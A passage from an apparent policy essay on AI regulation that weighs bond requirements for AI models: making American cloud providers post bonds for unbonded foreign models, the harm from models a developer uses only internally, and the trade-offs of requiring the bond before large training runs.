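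Regulators could partly close the gap by requiring American cloud companies to post a bond for any unbonded foreign model they offer. The companies would probably charge more for risky models or refuse to carry them. This would affect developers with no presence in the United States, as long as they wanted American customers, but not an attacker with a private copy.

A bond due at release would also not cover harm, such as the Hugging Face break-in, from models that a developer uses only internally. Requiring the bond before a large training run would prevent developers from avoiding it by keeping a model in-house, but regulators would again need a threshold that efficient rivals could not stay below.
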